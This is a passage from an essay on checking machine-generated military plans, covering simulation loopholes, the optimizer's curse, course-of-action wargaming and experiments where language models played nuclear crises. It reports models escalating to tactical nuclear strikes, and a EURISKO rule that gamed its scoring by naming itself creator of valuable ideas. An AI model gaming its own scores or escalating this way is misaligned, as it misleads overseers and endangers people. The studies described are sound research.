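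AlphaGo's simulation was complete because the rules of Go fully define the game. A move that wins in the simulation would also win in a real game, even if nobody can explain why. EURISKO's fleets also won fairly at Traveller, but they would have been informative to an admiral only if the game had modelled naval warfare accurately.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how new moves fare in Go, a game with complete rules. They examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's best choice. They counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that nobody in the record had played before.

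Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09. Novel moves became almost as good as familiar ones but not better, which is a more modest finding than the paper's title suggests. Familiar moves also improved, by about 0.60 points.

Copying doesn't fully explain the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This supports the idea that access to AI caused the improvement. Style may have changed less than quality. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games and found that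 AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the mix of opening moves.

For most of those 71 years, professionals' new moves were on average slightly worse than other moves. Novel moves became about as good as others once players could check their ideas against a program that was nearly always right about the game. Military staffs don't have a simulator that reliable. Novelty by this definition was also very easy to achieve, since 99% of openings were unique by move 21. A search planner that varies ship numbers, routes and departure times will just as easily produce combinations that nobody has written down.

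### SCEPTER's fast models and slow checks

DARPA's SCEPTER programme searches for options in simplified models, then has detailed simulators and people check the results. These checks also guard against options that succeed only by exploiting errors in the simplified models. At 10,000 times real speed, a 72-hour operation takes about 26 seconds to simulate, so one copy of the fast model could try more than 3,300 options in a day.

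DARPA lists several ways to get this speed. Designers can let units affect only those near them, treat a large force as a combination of small groups, or replace curved relationships with straight lines. Each simplification creates an error that the search might exploit. For instance, a model with only local effects could underrate a long-range missile, and the search would then favour options that such a missile would defeat.

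The detailed simulators should catch many such errors. But SCEPTER's fast models are abstractions of trusted models, so they may share the trusted models' mistakes. If both count cargo as delivered at the harbour entrance, a plan that uses ships too large for the harbour will pass both checks, and only the human reviewers could then reject it.

In a document about simplified models for simulations in general, DARPA (2025) asked for models that run faster than real time "with bounded error". A bound is valuable if it covers every option. Suppose the fast model's scores are always within 20 tonnes of the detailed simulator's. The winning option's score may be 20 tonnes too high and the best option's 20 tonnes too low, so the winner can be at most 40 tonnes worse than the best. An average error of 20 tonnes gives no such guarantee, because a search tends to pick the options with the largest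 errors in their favour.

DARPA has published SCEPTER's speed, but its public description gives no results from the checks. The most useful figure would be the share of winning options that remained good in the detailed simulators, and the next most useful would be a comparison with plans from experienced staff. The contractors' announcements include neither. BAE Systems announced an initial contract worth $8.3 million, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reports another $12 million for the second phase. The second contract shows that DARPA wanted the work to continue, but that is weak evidence of the options' quality.

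### COA-GPT in StarCraft II

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an older experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, did publish its scores. It used versions of GPT-4 instead of a search to write COAs for a simulated attack across a river. A simulation still scored the COAs, so a reviewer has to ask the same questions about the score.

The simulation was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with "siege tanks" standing in for Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units had to cross the river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat across a bridge. Each version of the system wrote five COAs, and the researchers simulated each COA ten times.

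The text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average, even without human help. One of those methods had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the average score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times, but it lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the other programs could give new orders throughout the battle.

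The scoring rule makes these results hard to interpret. A unit that crosses a bridge and then dies has no net effect on the score, and the published rule includes no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission. A plan could therefore score high even if its losses were unacceptable to a commander or the mission failed.

The 50 simulations per version also provide less evidence than they appear to. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so running one plan ten times adds little to the first run, and each average depends mainly on five plans. The human feedback was the same every time. By the end of its second round, people had supplied much of the plan, including the instruction for most of the ground force to split in two and advance on both enemy artillery units.

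The scripted enemy in the COA-GPT experiment moved to fixed positions at the crossings, fired on anything in range, and flew its aircraft on a set patrol. COA-GPT received the exact position of every enemy unit. The experiment showed that a 2023 language model could turn a map and a list of units into workable orders for a game, but it didn't test those orders with incomplete intelligence or against a commander who changed plans. Goecks and Waytowich called the opposing force simplistic and planned a more dynamic one.

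### Why the best score is too high

The option that scores highest in a simulation can be overrated even if the simulator has no loophole to exploit. Suppose a planner compares options that would each deliver 380 tonnes, 20 short of what the port needs, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 tonnes. The option with the highest score probably has an error that raised its score, so the planner may pick it in the belief that it meets the port's needs. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse".

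The size of the effect depends on the number of options. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected error, in standard deviations, is:

expected error = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here n is the number of options, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is below x. An option with error x wins if the other n − 1 errors are all lower, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n options could win.

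| Options compared | Expected error of the winner | Apparent delivery | Real delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 405 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 426 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 455 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 477 tonnes | 380 tonnes |

The winner seems to meet the requirement even with only three options. With 1,000 options, it seems to exceed the requirement comfortably, although the planner has found nothing better.

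Real options differ in quality, so a high score usually reflects some merit as well as some luck. A reviewer can allow for this by moving the score back towards the average:

best estimate = average + (score − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the options' true values, and E is the variance of the errors. If the options' true values average 300 tonnes with a standard deviation of 40, and the errors have a standard deviation of 30, the fraction V ÷ (V + E) is 1,600 ÷ 2,500, or 0.64. The best-scoring of 1,000 options would then score about 462 tonnes but be expected to deliver only 404. It would have about a 44% chance of delivering less than 400.

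The search was still worthwhile, because 404 tonnes is far better than the average of 300, but reporting 462 to the commander would be a mistake. A staff will rarely know V and E exactly, but it can estimate the errors by comparing the simulator's past predictions with exercise results. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a thousand variants of one ferry plan share many errors. This makes the effect of luck smaller than the table suggests, but a shared error can raise all of their scores together.

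### Five ways to check a winning option

The reviewer can start by rerunning the best few options in the same simulator with new random numbers. Luck in the original runs won't inflate the new scores, because the new scores weren't used to choose the options. Rerunning won't correct for a mistake in the simulator, which will be the same in every run.

Finding that kind of mistake takes a second model, preferably one built by different people from different data. It can be as simple as the hour-by-hour calculation for the port, which would expose the oversized ships because it requires every ship to use a berth. The reviewer should also put a conventional option, such as the two naval ships, through both models. If the night run and the naval ships each lose 50 tonnes in the second model, that model gives lower results in general. If only the night run loses 50 tonnes, the models differ on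 something the ferries depend on, and the reviewer needs to identify it before trusting either score.

Varying the simulator's parameters can reveal an option that depends on an exact number. If EURISKO's crews of 101 had been two people smaller, the first hit would have left only ten. A search for a ferry route might choose one that passes 200 metres outside the range of a simulated radar. If a 10% increase in that range ruins the plan, the plan relies on knowing the range more precisely than any intelligence officer does. Some sharp limits are real, such as the depth of a harbour, so a plan that fails after a small change is a reason to check the figure but doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong.

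Once the reviewer suspects a loophole, the programmers can close it and score the same option again. Any drop in the score shows how much of the option's advantage came from the loophole. They should then repeat the search, because it may find another loophole. Lenat wrote that the rule changes for 1982 introduced more loopholes than they removed.

The reviewer should also ask what physical or human mechanism produces the gain, and trace the points recorded in the simulator's log to the events that earned them. Johnson describes a case where this kind of check exposed a rule of thumb in the program EURISKO that kept rising in value without doing anything useful. The rule had been entering its own name as the creator of the program's most valuable ideas.

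There is no mechanism for the crew of 101. There is a partial one for the large number of small ships, because when a force is spread over more hulls, each loss removes a smaller share of it. The night run relies on the same idea. But free ammunition and rapid repairs also helped EURISKO's fleet. An option can combine a real advantage with a false one, so an option with a plausible explanation still needs the other checks.

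Sometimes an option will pass all of these tests and nobody will be able to explain it. It could be the military equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, and rejecting it automatically would waste the search. The staff can try the doubtful part on a small scale, for example by timing how long one loaded ferry takes to unload at a similar quay. That would measure the unloading speed, but it wouldn't test whether the enemy would let twelve ferries through.

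## Working out how the adversary would respond

The enemy will see part of the night run, guess at the rest and try to stop it. Staffs work out how the enemy would respond through course-of-action (COA) wargaming, usually by talking through an option over a map, one move at a time. CIMSEC, a maritime security website, classes this as an analytic game, which produces findings about the plan. Other wargames exist mainly to train their players.

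### Playing out an option

The staff begins by choosing what the enemy will do, normally the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one, meaning the one that would do the plan most harm. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* lists refining these two courses among the results of the wargame, so the staff can revise them as it plays.

At the port, suppose the enemy has enough radar, drones and missiles to watch only one of two routes. The naval ships need the deep main approach, while the ferries can use a shallow coastal channel. The intelligence officer thinks the enemy will most likely watch the main approach, because warships have to use it. But the most dangerous enemy course depends on which option the staff is testing. It is watching the channel if the option uses ferries, and watching the main approach if it uses naval ships. If the staff picks one "most dangerous"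 course for every option, it will test one option against the enemy's best reply and the other against a weaker one.

Each turn then covers one task, event or period. According to Marine Corps University's *5-32 WG Process*, the players discuss the friendly action, the likely reaction of the enemy and the local population, and the friendly counteraction. The friendly side gets two moves to the enemy's one because the purpose is to validate and improve the friendly option. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the enemy only reacts. A real enemy might act first, for example by mining a channel a week earlier, so the enemy should move first in at least some turns.

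Who plays the enemy also matters. In an arrangement described in Small Wars Journal, the intelligence section supplies the enemy's scheme of manoeuvre and adjusts it during the game, while the red team leader plays the enemy commander throughout. This division keeps intelligence officers from deciding whether their own predictions come true.

Someone also has to write down what happens, and a useful record covers much more than who won. Marine Corps University's *5-2 COA WG Diagram* calls for recording strengths and weaknesses, risks, shortages, and the branches and later operations that need more planning.

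### Belts, avenues and boxes

A staff rarely has time to play every hour of an option, so it has to decide which parts to play and in what order. Marine Corps University's *5-22 WG Techniques* lists four ways to do this. One is to go through the key events or essential tasks in sequence, and the other three divide up the ground.

The belt method divides the area of operations into strips that run across its whole width, and the staff plays them one at a time. Marine Corps University's *5-25 Belt Method* recommends it for operations in phases, such as a river crossing, and for enemies deployed in clear layers. If time is short, the staff can play only the belts where it expects critical events. An older Army lesson hosted by the Federation of American Scientists recommends belts over other methods because they make the staff consider together all the forces that could affect an event. A belt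 can also be a period of time. Planners at US Forces-Iraq used the four quarters of 2011 as belts, according to *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming*.

The avenue-in-depth method follows one route from start to finish before turning to the next. For the port, the staff would trace the ferries' journey along the coastal channel from quay to berth, then the ships' journey up the main approach. This makes each journey easy to follow, but the staff may forget that a missile battery could move from one route to the other.

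The box method isolates one critical area and examines it in detail. Marine Corps University's *5-26 Box Method* gives a landing beach and a raid objective as examples, and recommends the method when time is limited. The obvious box for the night run is the harbour, where twelve ferries have to share two berths.

With belts, the record of the night run might look like this:

| Belt | Friendly action | Enemy reaction | Friendly counteraction | Entry in the record |
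|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading quay | Twelve ferries load for 10 hours | A drone spots them | Load at several quays | The enemy may know before the ferries sail |
| Open sea | The ferries sail together | A missile battery moves towards the channel | Recall the ferries and send the naval ships | The commander must know where the battery is |
| Coastal channel | The ferries enter in a line | Missiles sink four | The other eight continue | 320 tonnes arrive, 80 too few |
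| Harbour | Two ferries unload at a time | Shelling closes a berth | Small boats take cargo ashore | Nobody has found any small boats |

The entry about the battery needs a time. The lesson that FAS hosts defines a decision point as the time and place at which the commander must decide whether to use something. Suppose the naval ships need 40 hours from the order to sail until their last cargo is ashore. The commander must then decide by hour 32, when the ferries still have 112 nautical miles to go. A report at hour 35 that the battery has moved would come too late for the ships to meet the deadline. The game has therefore given the staff a usable instruction to have a drone over the battery before hour 32.

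Staffs find it hard to work out how the adversary would respond. An instructor writing in Small Wars Journal identifies four steps that give them trouble: listing the critical events and decision points, choosing a method, choosing how to record the results, and playing the game itself.

### When the game becomes a rehearsal

COA wargaming goes wrong most easily before anyone makes a move. The Marine Corps Association's *EMLCOA 2.0* (short for "enemy's most likely course of action") describes circular reasoning in how officers write orders. They are supposed to base the friendly plan on what the enemy will probably do, but in practice they already have a plan in mind and describe an enemy that suits it. Focus groups showed that this gave the enemy too little agency and led to poor analysis.

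A staff that likes the night run will tend to script an enemy that watches the main approach. When the ferries get through in the game, the staff takes this as support for the plan, though it decided the result when it placed the enemy's radar. A game like this rehearses the plan, which helps in checking timings, but it doesn't test the plan.

Machine planners can make circular reasoning harder to notice. Park and colleagues stress that plans depend heavily on the predicted enemy courses of action, and that a plan built on a wrong prediction may fail. If one model writes the friendly option, the enemy's likely course and the reactions in the wargame, all three can rest on the same mistaken assumption, which no officer has had to consider long enough to doubt.

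The record usually shows when a wargame has only rehearsed the plan. Every enemy reaction causes a short delay, the friendly side always has an answer ready, and the option never changes. To prevent this, the staff can give the enemy player an objective and only the information that the enemy could have. Both sides then write down their moves before either reveals them. The enemy player must also be able to win. If losing three ferries would make the mission fail, a game in which the umpire never lets the enemy sink three hasn't tested whether the enemy could defeat the plan.

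Someone playing the enemy should also avoid planning like an officer of their own side. Russian planners, for example, rely more on set forms and calculation than American planners do, so an American who asks "what would I do here?" may mispredict what a Russian commander would do.

### The port as a game with two choices each

After playing each combination of route and enemy watch, the staff can estimate how much cargo would arrive on average.

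| Expected tonnes delivered | Enemy watches the main approach | Enemy watches the coastal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Two naval ships | 300 | 420 |
| Twelve ferries | 460 | 120 |

Neither option is better in both columns, so the choice depends on how likely the enemy is to watch each route. If p is the probability that it watches the main approach, the expected deliveries are:

ships = 300p + 420(1 − p) = 420 − 120p

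ferries = 460p + 120(1 − p) = 120 + 340p

The two are equal when 460p = 300, or p = 0.652. The ferries are better only if the staff puts the probability of a watch on the main approach above 65%. Calling a watch there the "most likely" course isn't enough, because if the adversary has two courses, one with a 55% probability is the most likely, and the ships would still deliver more. The staff gets the threshold from the wargame, and the intelligence officer has to say whether the evidence supports a probability above it.

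In the worst case, where the enemy has guessed right, the ferries would deliver 120 tonnes, the cargo of three ferries, while the ships would still deliver 300.

The 65% threshold depends on estimates, so the reviewer should vary them. The least certain is probably the 120 tonnes delivered if the ferries are caught, since it assumes a number of losses in a fight that hasn't happened. If they delivered 200 tonnes when caught, the threshold would fall to 58%, and if they delivered only 40, it would rise to 70%. An intelligence officer who is 80% sure of the main approach can recommend the ferries at any of these thresholds, but an officer who is only 60% sure needs to know which one is right.

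The probability p treats the enemy's choice as if it were weather. But the enemy is also trying to guess the staff's choice, and if it expects ferries it will watch the channel. One defence is to choose at random. Let q be the probability of sending the ships:

delivery if the enemy watches the main approach = 300q + 460(1 − q) = 460 − 160q

delivery if the enemy watches the channel = 420q + 120(1 − q) = 120 + 300q

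These are equal when q = 0.739. If the commander sends the ships about 74% of the time and the ferries about 26%, the expected delivery is about 342 tonnes wherever the enemy looks. No other mixture guarantees as much. Always sending the ships guarantees only 300 tonnes, so choosing unpredictably raises the guaranteed expected delivery by about 42 tonnes.

Few commanders would want to choose a convoy's plan at random, and a mixture is less reassuring for a single operation than its average suggests. If the enemy also mixes its choices in the best way, there is still about a 9% chance that the ferries sail into a watched channel and deliver 120 tonnes. The calculation is most useful when a port needs supplies every week. For a single run, it is mainly useful for showing the staff why they should avoid predictable choices.

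Expected tonnes may also be the wrong measure, because the port needs 400 tonnes. If the figures in the table were exact, the ships would meet that requirement only when the enemy watched the channel, and the ferries only when it watched the main approach. A commander who cared only about reaching 400 would choose the ferries whenever p was above 50%. Between 50% and 65%, the right choice depends on whether 300 tonnes would keep the port running for a while or would be nearly as bad as 120.

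Finding out where the enemy is watching helps more than any mixture. If the enemy watches the main approach 65% of the time, and the staff always learns where it is watching before choosing, the staff can send whichever vessels will get through and deliver about 446 tonnes on average. That is 104 tonnes more than the best mixture delivers, which is a good argument for choosing the drone over the battery.

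### What surprise is worth

The ferries deliver 460 tonnes if the enemy isn't expecting them and 120 if it is, so 340 of the 460 tonnes depend on surprise. The ships get no such gain from secrecy because the enemy already expects them.

Suppose the enemy detects or predicts the ferries with probability d, and otherwise watches the main approach. The ferries then deliver an average of 460 − 340d tonnes, while the ships deliver 300. If d exceeds 47%, the ferries deliver less than the ships, even though the option is just as original.

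The chance of discovery could easily reach 47%. Loading and sailing take more than 44 hours, much of that in daylight, and any ferry owner or crew member the staff approaches might talk. But the enemy has to learn of the plan early enough to act. If its missile battery needs ten hours to move and set up, news that arrives after about hour 34 will come too late for it to catch the ferries before they reach the port.

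The enemy could still catch them in the harbour. Unloading all twelve takes another 24 hours, and by then their destination is obvious, so the staff needs a plan for defending the harbour that doesn't rely on secrecy. The surprise will also work only once at best, because after one successful run the enemy will know about the channel, and the value of p will be different for the second run.

### Whether a similar model could predict the option

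An enemy doesn't need to detect the ferries if it can predict that the staff will use them. It may be able to use the same commercial model as the staff, or one that gives similar answers, and ask how to supply a cut-off port. It wouldn't have the staff's exact request or classified data, but it could try many versions of the request.

A planner that answers differently each time may still be vulnerable to this. Suppose it proposes ferries in 80% of runs and the commander accepts whatever it proposes. An enemy that discovers this rate will watch the channel all the time, and the port will receive 0.2 × 420 + 0.8 × 120 = 180 tonnes on average. The planner's proportions are nearly the reverse of those in the best mixture.

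Models differ in how easily an enemy could predict their answers from repeated runs. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer to an escalation question all five times for 72% of prompts, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for only 25%. Changing the country the model advised also changed its answers, so an enemy who guessed the request poorly would predict them less accurately.

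*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides direct evidence of how well models predict one another. In this experiment at King's College London, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Each move had a value on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only descriptions of the moves, not the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149.

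Payne considers the models generally accurate. An 85-point error is small near the top of the ladder, but near the bottom it's more than the gap between a major conventional operation (80) and nuclear signalling (125). The worst errors came when an opponent departed from its usual behaviour. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's bluffing might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

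So an enemy with a model could probably predict a headquarters that repeats its past behaviour or accepts the planner's favourite answer. It would do worse against one that departs from its record. The staff can estimate how predictable its plan is by again counting how often several models propose ferries, this time giving them the facts the enemy is likely to know. If most of the models name the coastal channel, the 47% figure looks optimistic.

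### Experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

A model that can forecast an opponent might also be able to play one. It would be available at any hour and could replay the same turn fifty times. But it is useful in that role only if its choices resemble the real enemy's, and the early experiments tested a slightly different question.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In its first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless, it misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to respond again. For this second move, the researchers randomly assigned China either an aggressive posture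 or one that favoured the status quo.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game. For each configuration, one model simulated 80 games, writing a whole team's discussion and choosing the team's actions. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 possible actions, and found no significant difference on 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The most capable model therefore matched people on the fewest actions. The counts also overstate the agreement, because a comparison with 48 human teams can miss real differences. Some of the differences found were important. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

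When the models wrote more dialogue between the players, they also chose more aggressive actions and more actions in total. The dialogue was poor because the simulated advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Instructions to argue didn't change this.

In some games the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and in others as an aggressive sociopath. The models' choices did not differ significantly. This is the most worrying result for a staff that wants a model to play the enemy, because an officer who asked one of these models to play a cautious commander and then a reckless one might have got much the same decisions from both.

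All three models are now obsolete. They played Americans while China followed a script, so the experiment measured how well they imitated a group of mostly US-oriented experts and is weak evidence of how well they would imitate Chinese leaders. The newer models that Jensen and colleagues tested did change their answers depending on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, and a quarter of a reviewed sample of answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This is better than ignoring the description, but nobody knows whether the differences between countries are the right size.

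### Eight nations and a fortnight

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models play every side. Eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from negotiating trade agreements to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models in three starting situations, one without any initial conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

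The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. All five models escalated at the start, and none of their scores fell significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when this would happen.

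Nuclear attacks were rare among the models trained to follow instructions safely. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, chose them about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. In each simulation one model played all eight nations, so a model that tended to escalate always faced seven copies of itself. No human group played the same game.

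Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, objected that users could easily reduce escalation. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's randomness almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Each result comes from ten runs of one model, and the game did not measure whether the nations achieved anything besides avoiding escalation.

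Adding fewer than 50 words to a request of about 1,800 more than halved the enemy's aggression. This is fairly reassuring as a reply to fears about machine advice, but it's a problem for someone who wants a realistic enemy. The person who writes the request can largely set how fierce the enemy is, perhaps without meaning to. A staff that prefers the night run could write itself a mild opponent, and the game would again be a rehearsal, this time with a machine playing the compliant enemy.

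### Three models in nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 experiment was a harder test of play against an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. Each side announced a move before choosing its actual one, so it could bluff. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew this was an accident.

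| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of its games with tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The models behaved like recognisable opponents. Claude did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further in 60–70% of its more serious moves. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool. But 95% of the games included tactical nuclear strikes, a rate with no precedent in real crises between nuclear powers. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule escalated two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 (a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign) to all-out war.

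The ladder also had eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Real commanders sometimes withdraw, bargain or let a convoy pass because stopping it isn't worth it. If a model used to list an enemy's possible responses never proposes such moves, that isn't evidence that the enemy won't make them.

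GPT-5.2's typical peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a time limit. The port has a 72-hour deadline, so a staff that mentions it to the simulated enemy may get a much more violent opponent than one that leaves it out. The real enemy may or may not know about the deadline, so the staff has reason to run the simulation both with and without it.

There is reason to be cautious about these numbers, which come from only twenty-one games. The deadline was part of the scenario, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. No people played the games for comparison. The models had defined ways to win and leaders with assigned temperaments. Newer versions have replaced all three models. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and thinks such simulations are useful only after they are calibrated against human reasoning.

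The design of a game may affect the result as much as the model does. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, where it answered single questions with no opponent and nothing to win. Every model there chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. The benchmark counts answers and the tournament counts whole games, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the benchmark alone would have been a poor guide to the tournament's results.

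### Giving the simulated enemy a job it can do

These experiments show that models can quickly produce coherent reactions, including deception and sudden changes of approach, but they don't support using a model's choice to forecast what a particular enemy will do. A staff can use models to generate more possible enemy moves and then have people judge them. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also favours keeping human operators in control of such simulations, although its list of possible uses came from Microsoft's Copilot.

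For the port, an officer would describe the situation to a model as the enemy sees it, leave out the staff's preferred option, and ask how the enemy could stop supplies from arriving. It helps to use more than one model and to ask for restrained reactions as well as violent ones. The intelligence officer and the enemy player then go through the list.

| Reaction from the model | Judgement by the staff |
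|---|---|
| Mine the harbour entrance | Possible, and it would stop ships and ferries alike |
| Let the ferries in, then shell the berths | Possible, since unloading takes 24 hours |
| Stop one ferry and offer to let medicine through | Possible, and the commander needs an answer ready |
| Attack in the open sea with submarines | Intelligence places none in the area, so drop it |

The possibility of mines shows why this is worth an hour. The payoff table had two columns because the staff had thought of two things the enemy could do. Mining the harbour would add a third, in which the ships and the ferries might both deliver almost nothing. Getting a minesweeper would then matter more to the commander than choosing between ships and ferries. A person who played the enemy well would probably have thought of mines too.

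Judging the enemy's possible reactions takes knowledge that the model may not have. Someone must check whether the enemy has the weapon each reaction requires, how long it would need to act, whether it has done anything similar before, and what it would gain. Any reaction that passes these checks and would change the plan should go into the next turn of the wargame, with a person playing the enemy commander.

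The staff must also not use the share of the model's answers as p. If a simulated enemy watches the main approach in 14 of 20 runs, the share is 70%, which seems to favour the ferries. But with so few runs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A thousand runs would narrow that range, but they would still only measure how often the model watches the main approach, so the staff would need the drone to find out whether the enemy's radar is pointing there.

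## What red-team records and experiments show

A red team is a group outside the planning team that challenges the plan and its assumptions. Armed forces used red teams, and war games against an opponent free to choose its own moves, long before they had machine planners. A machine's options will go through the same process, so it matters how often that process has caught bad plans made by confident people.

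### The Japanese games before Midway

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and destroy the carriers that came to defend it. From 1 to 4 May its senior commanders rehearsed the operation in a tabletop war game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The chief umpire was Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff of the fleet that had written the plan.

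In the familiar story, American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers during the war game, and an umpire rolled dice and gave them nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat, and *Kaga* reappeared in a later game. A month later, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers in the real battle. *Battle of Midway*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a stronger version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible.

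Rob Doane, a museum curator, gives good reasons for doubt in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). The bombers in the game flew from Midway. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and all of them missed, while dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Nine hits was very unlikely, so an umpire could reasonably overrule it. The only witness to the incident is Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and published his account in 1951 for readers critical of Japan's wartime leaders. Historians have since shown that several of his other claims about the war were false.

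Fuchida's book also describes a less famous episode that reflects better on Ugaki. He asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were attacking the island. The reply was so vague that there seemed to be no plan for it. This was the flaw that mattered in June. Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, kept about half of his aircraft in reserve, armed to attack ships. But on the morning of the battle, before any scout had reported American ships, he ordered them rearmed for a second strike on the island.

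According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009), a last round of games that ended on 25 May exposed a gap in the planned air searches, south of the line between Hawaii and Midway. The carriers sailed at dawn on 27 May, which left almost no time to change the search plan.

If these accounts are right, the games found two real weaknesses, and neither finding changed the plan enough to help. Ugaki may have been right that level bombers would miss, but the carriers were still vulnerable to any attack that hit, which is a more useful lesson than anything about the dice. A staff can make the same mistake with the port. An umpire who decides that shelling couldn't close a berth in twenty minutes should still ask what happens if something else closes it.

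### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a three-week, $250 million experiment with 13,500 personnel and 42 linked computer models. It tested "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and coordinated pressure could defeat an enemy quickly. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side, Blue, faced Red, a rogue commander in a Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red.

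Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, describes how Red decided to attack. Blue had moved warships into the Gulf and issued eight demands with a deadline of 27 July, which Red took to be the planned start of the war. Red avoided radio, sent its most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lamps. On 26 July it rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue didn't react. Red then struck first, with aircraft, missiles and ships.

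Blue's own analysts had anticipated part of this. In their assessment of 15 July, they noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a major American ship with many missiles at nearly the same moment. Blue did not account for this in its plan.

The attack sank much of the fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warships judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise controllers counted only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the controllers chose this number to leave Blue with enough ships to continue.

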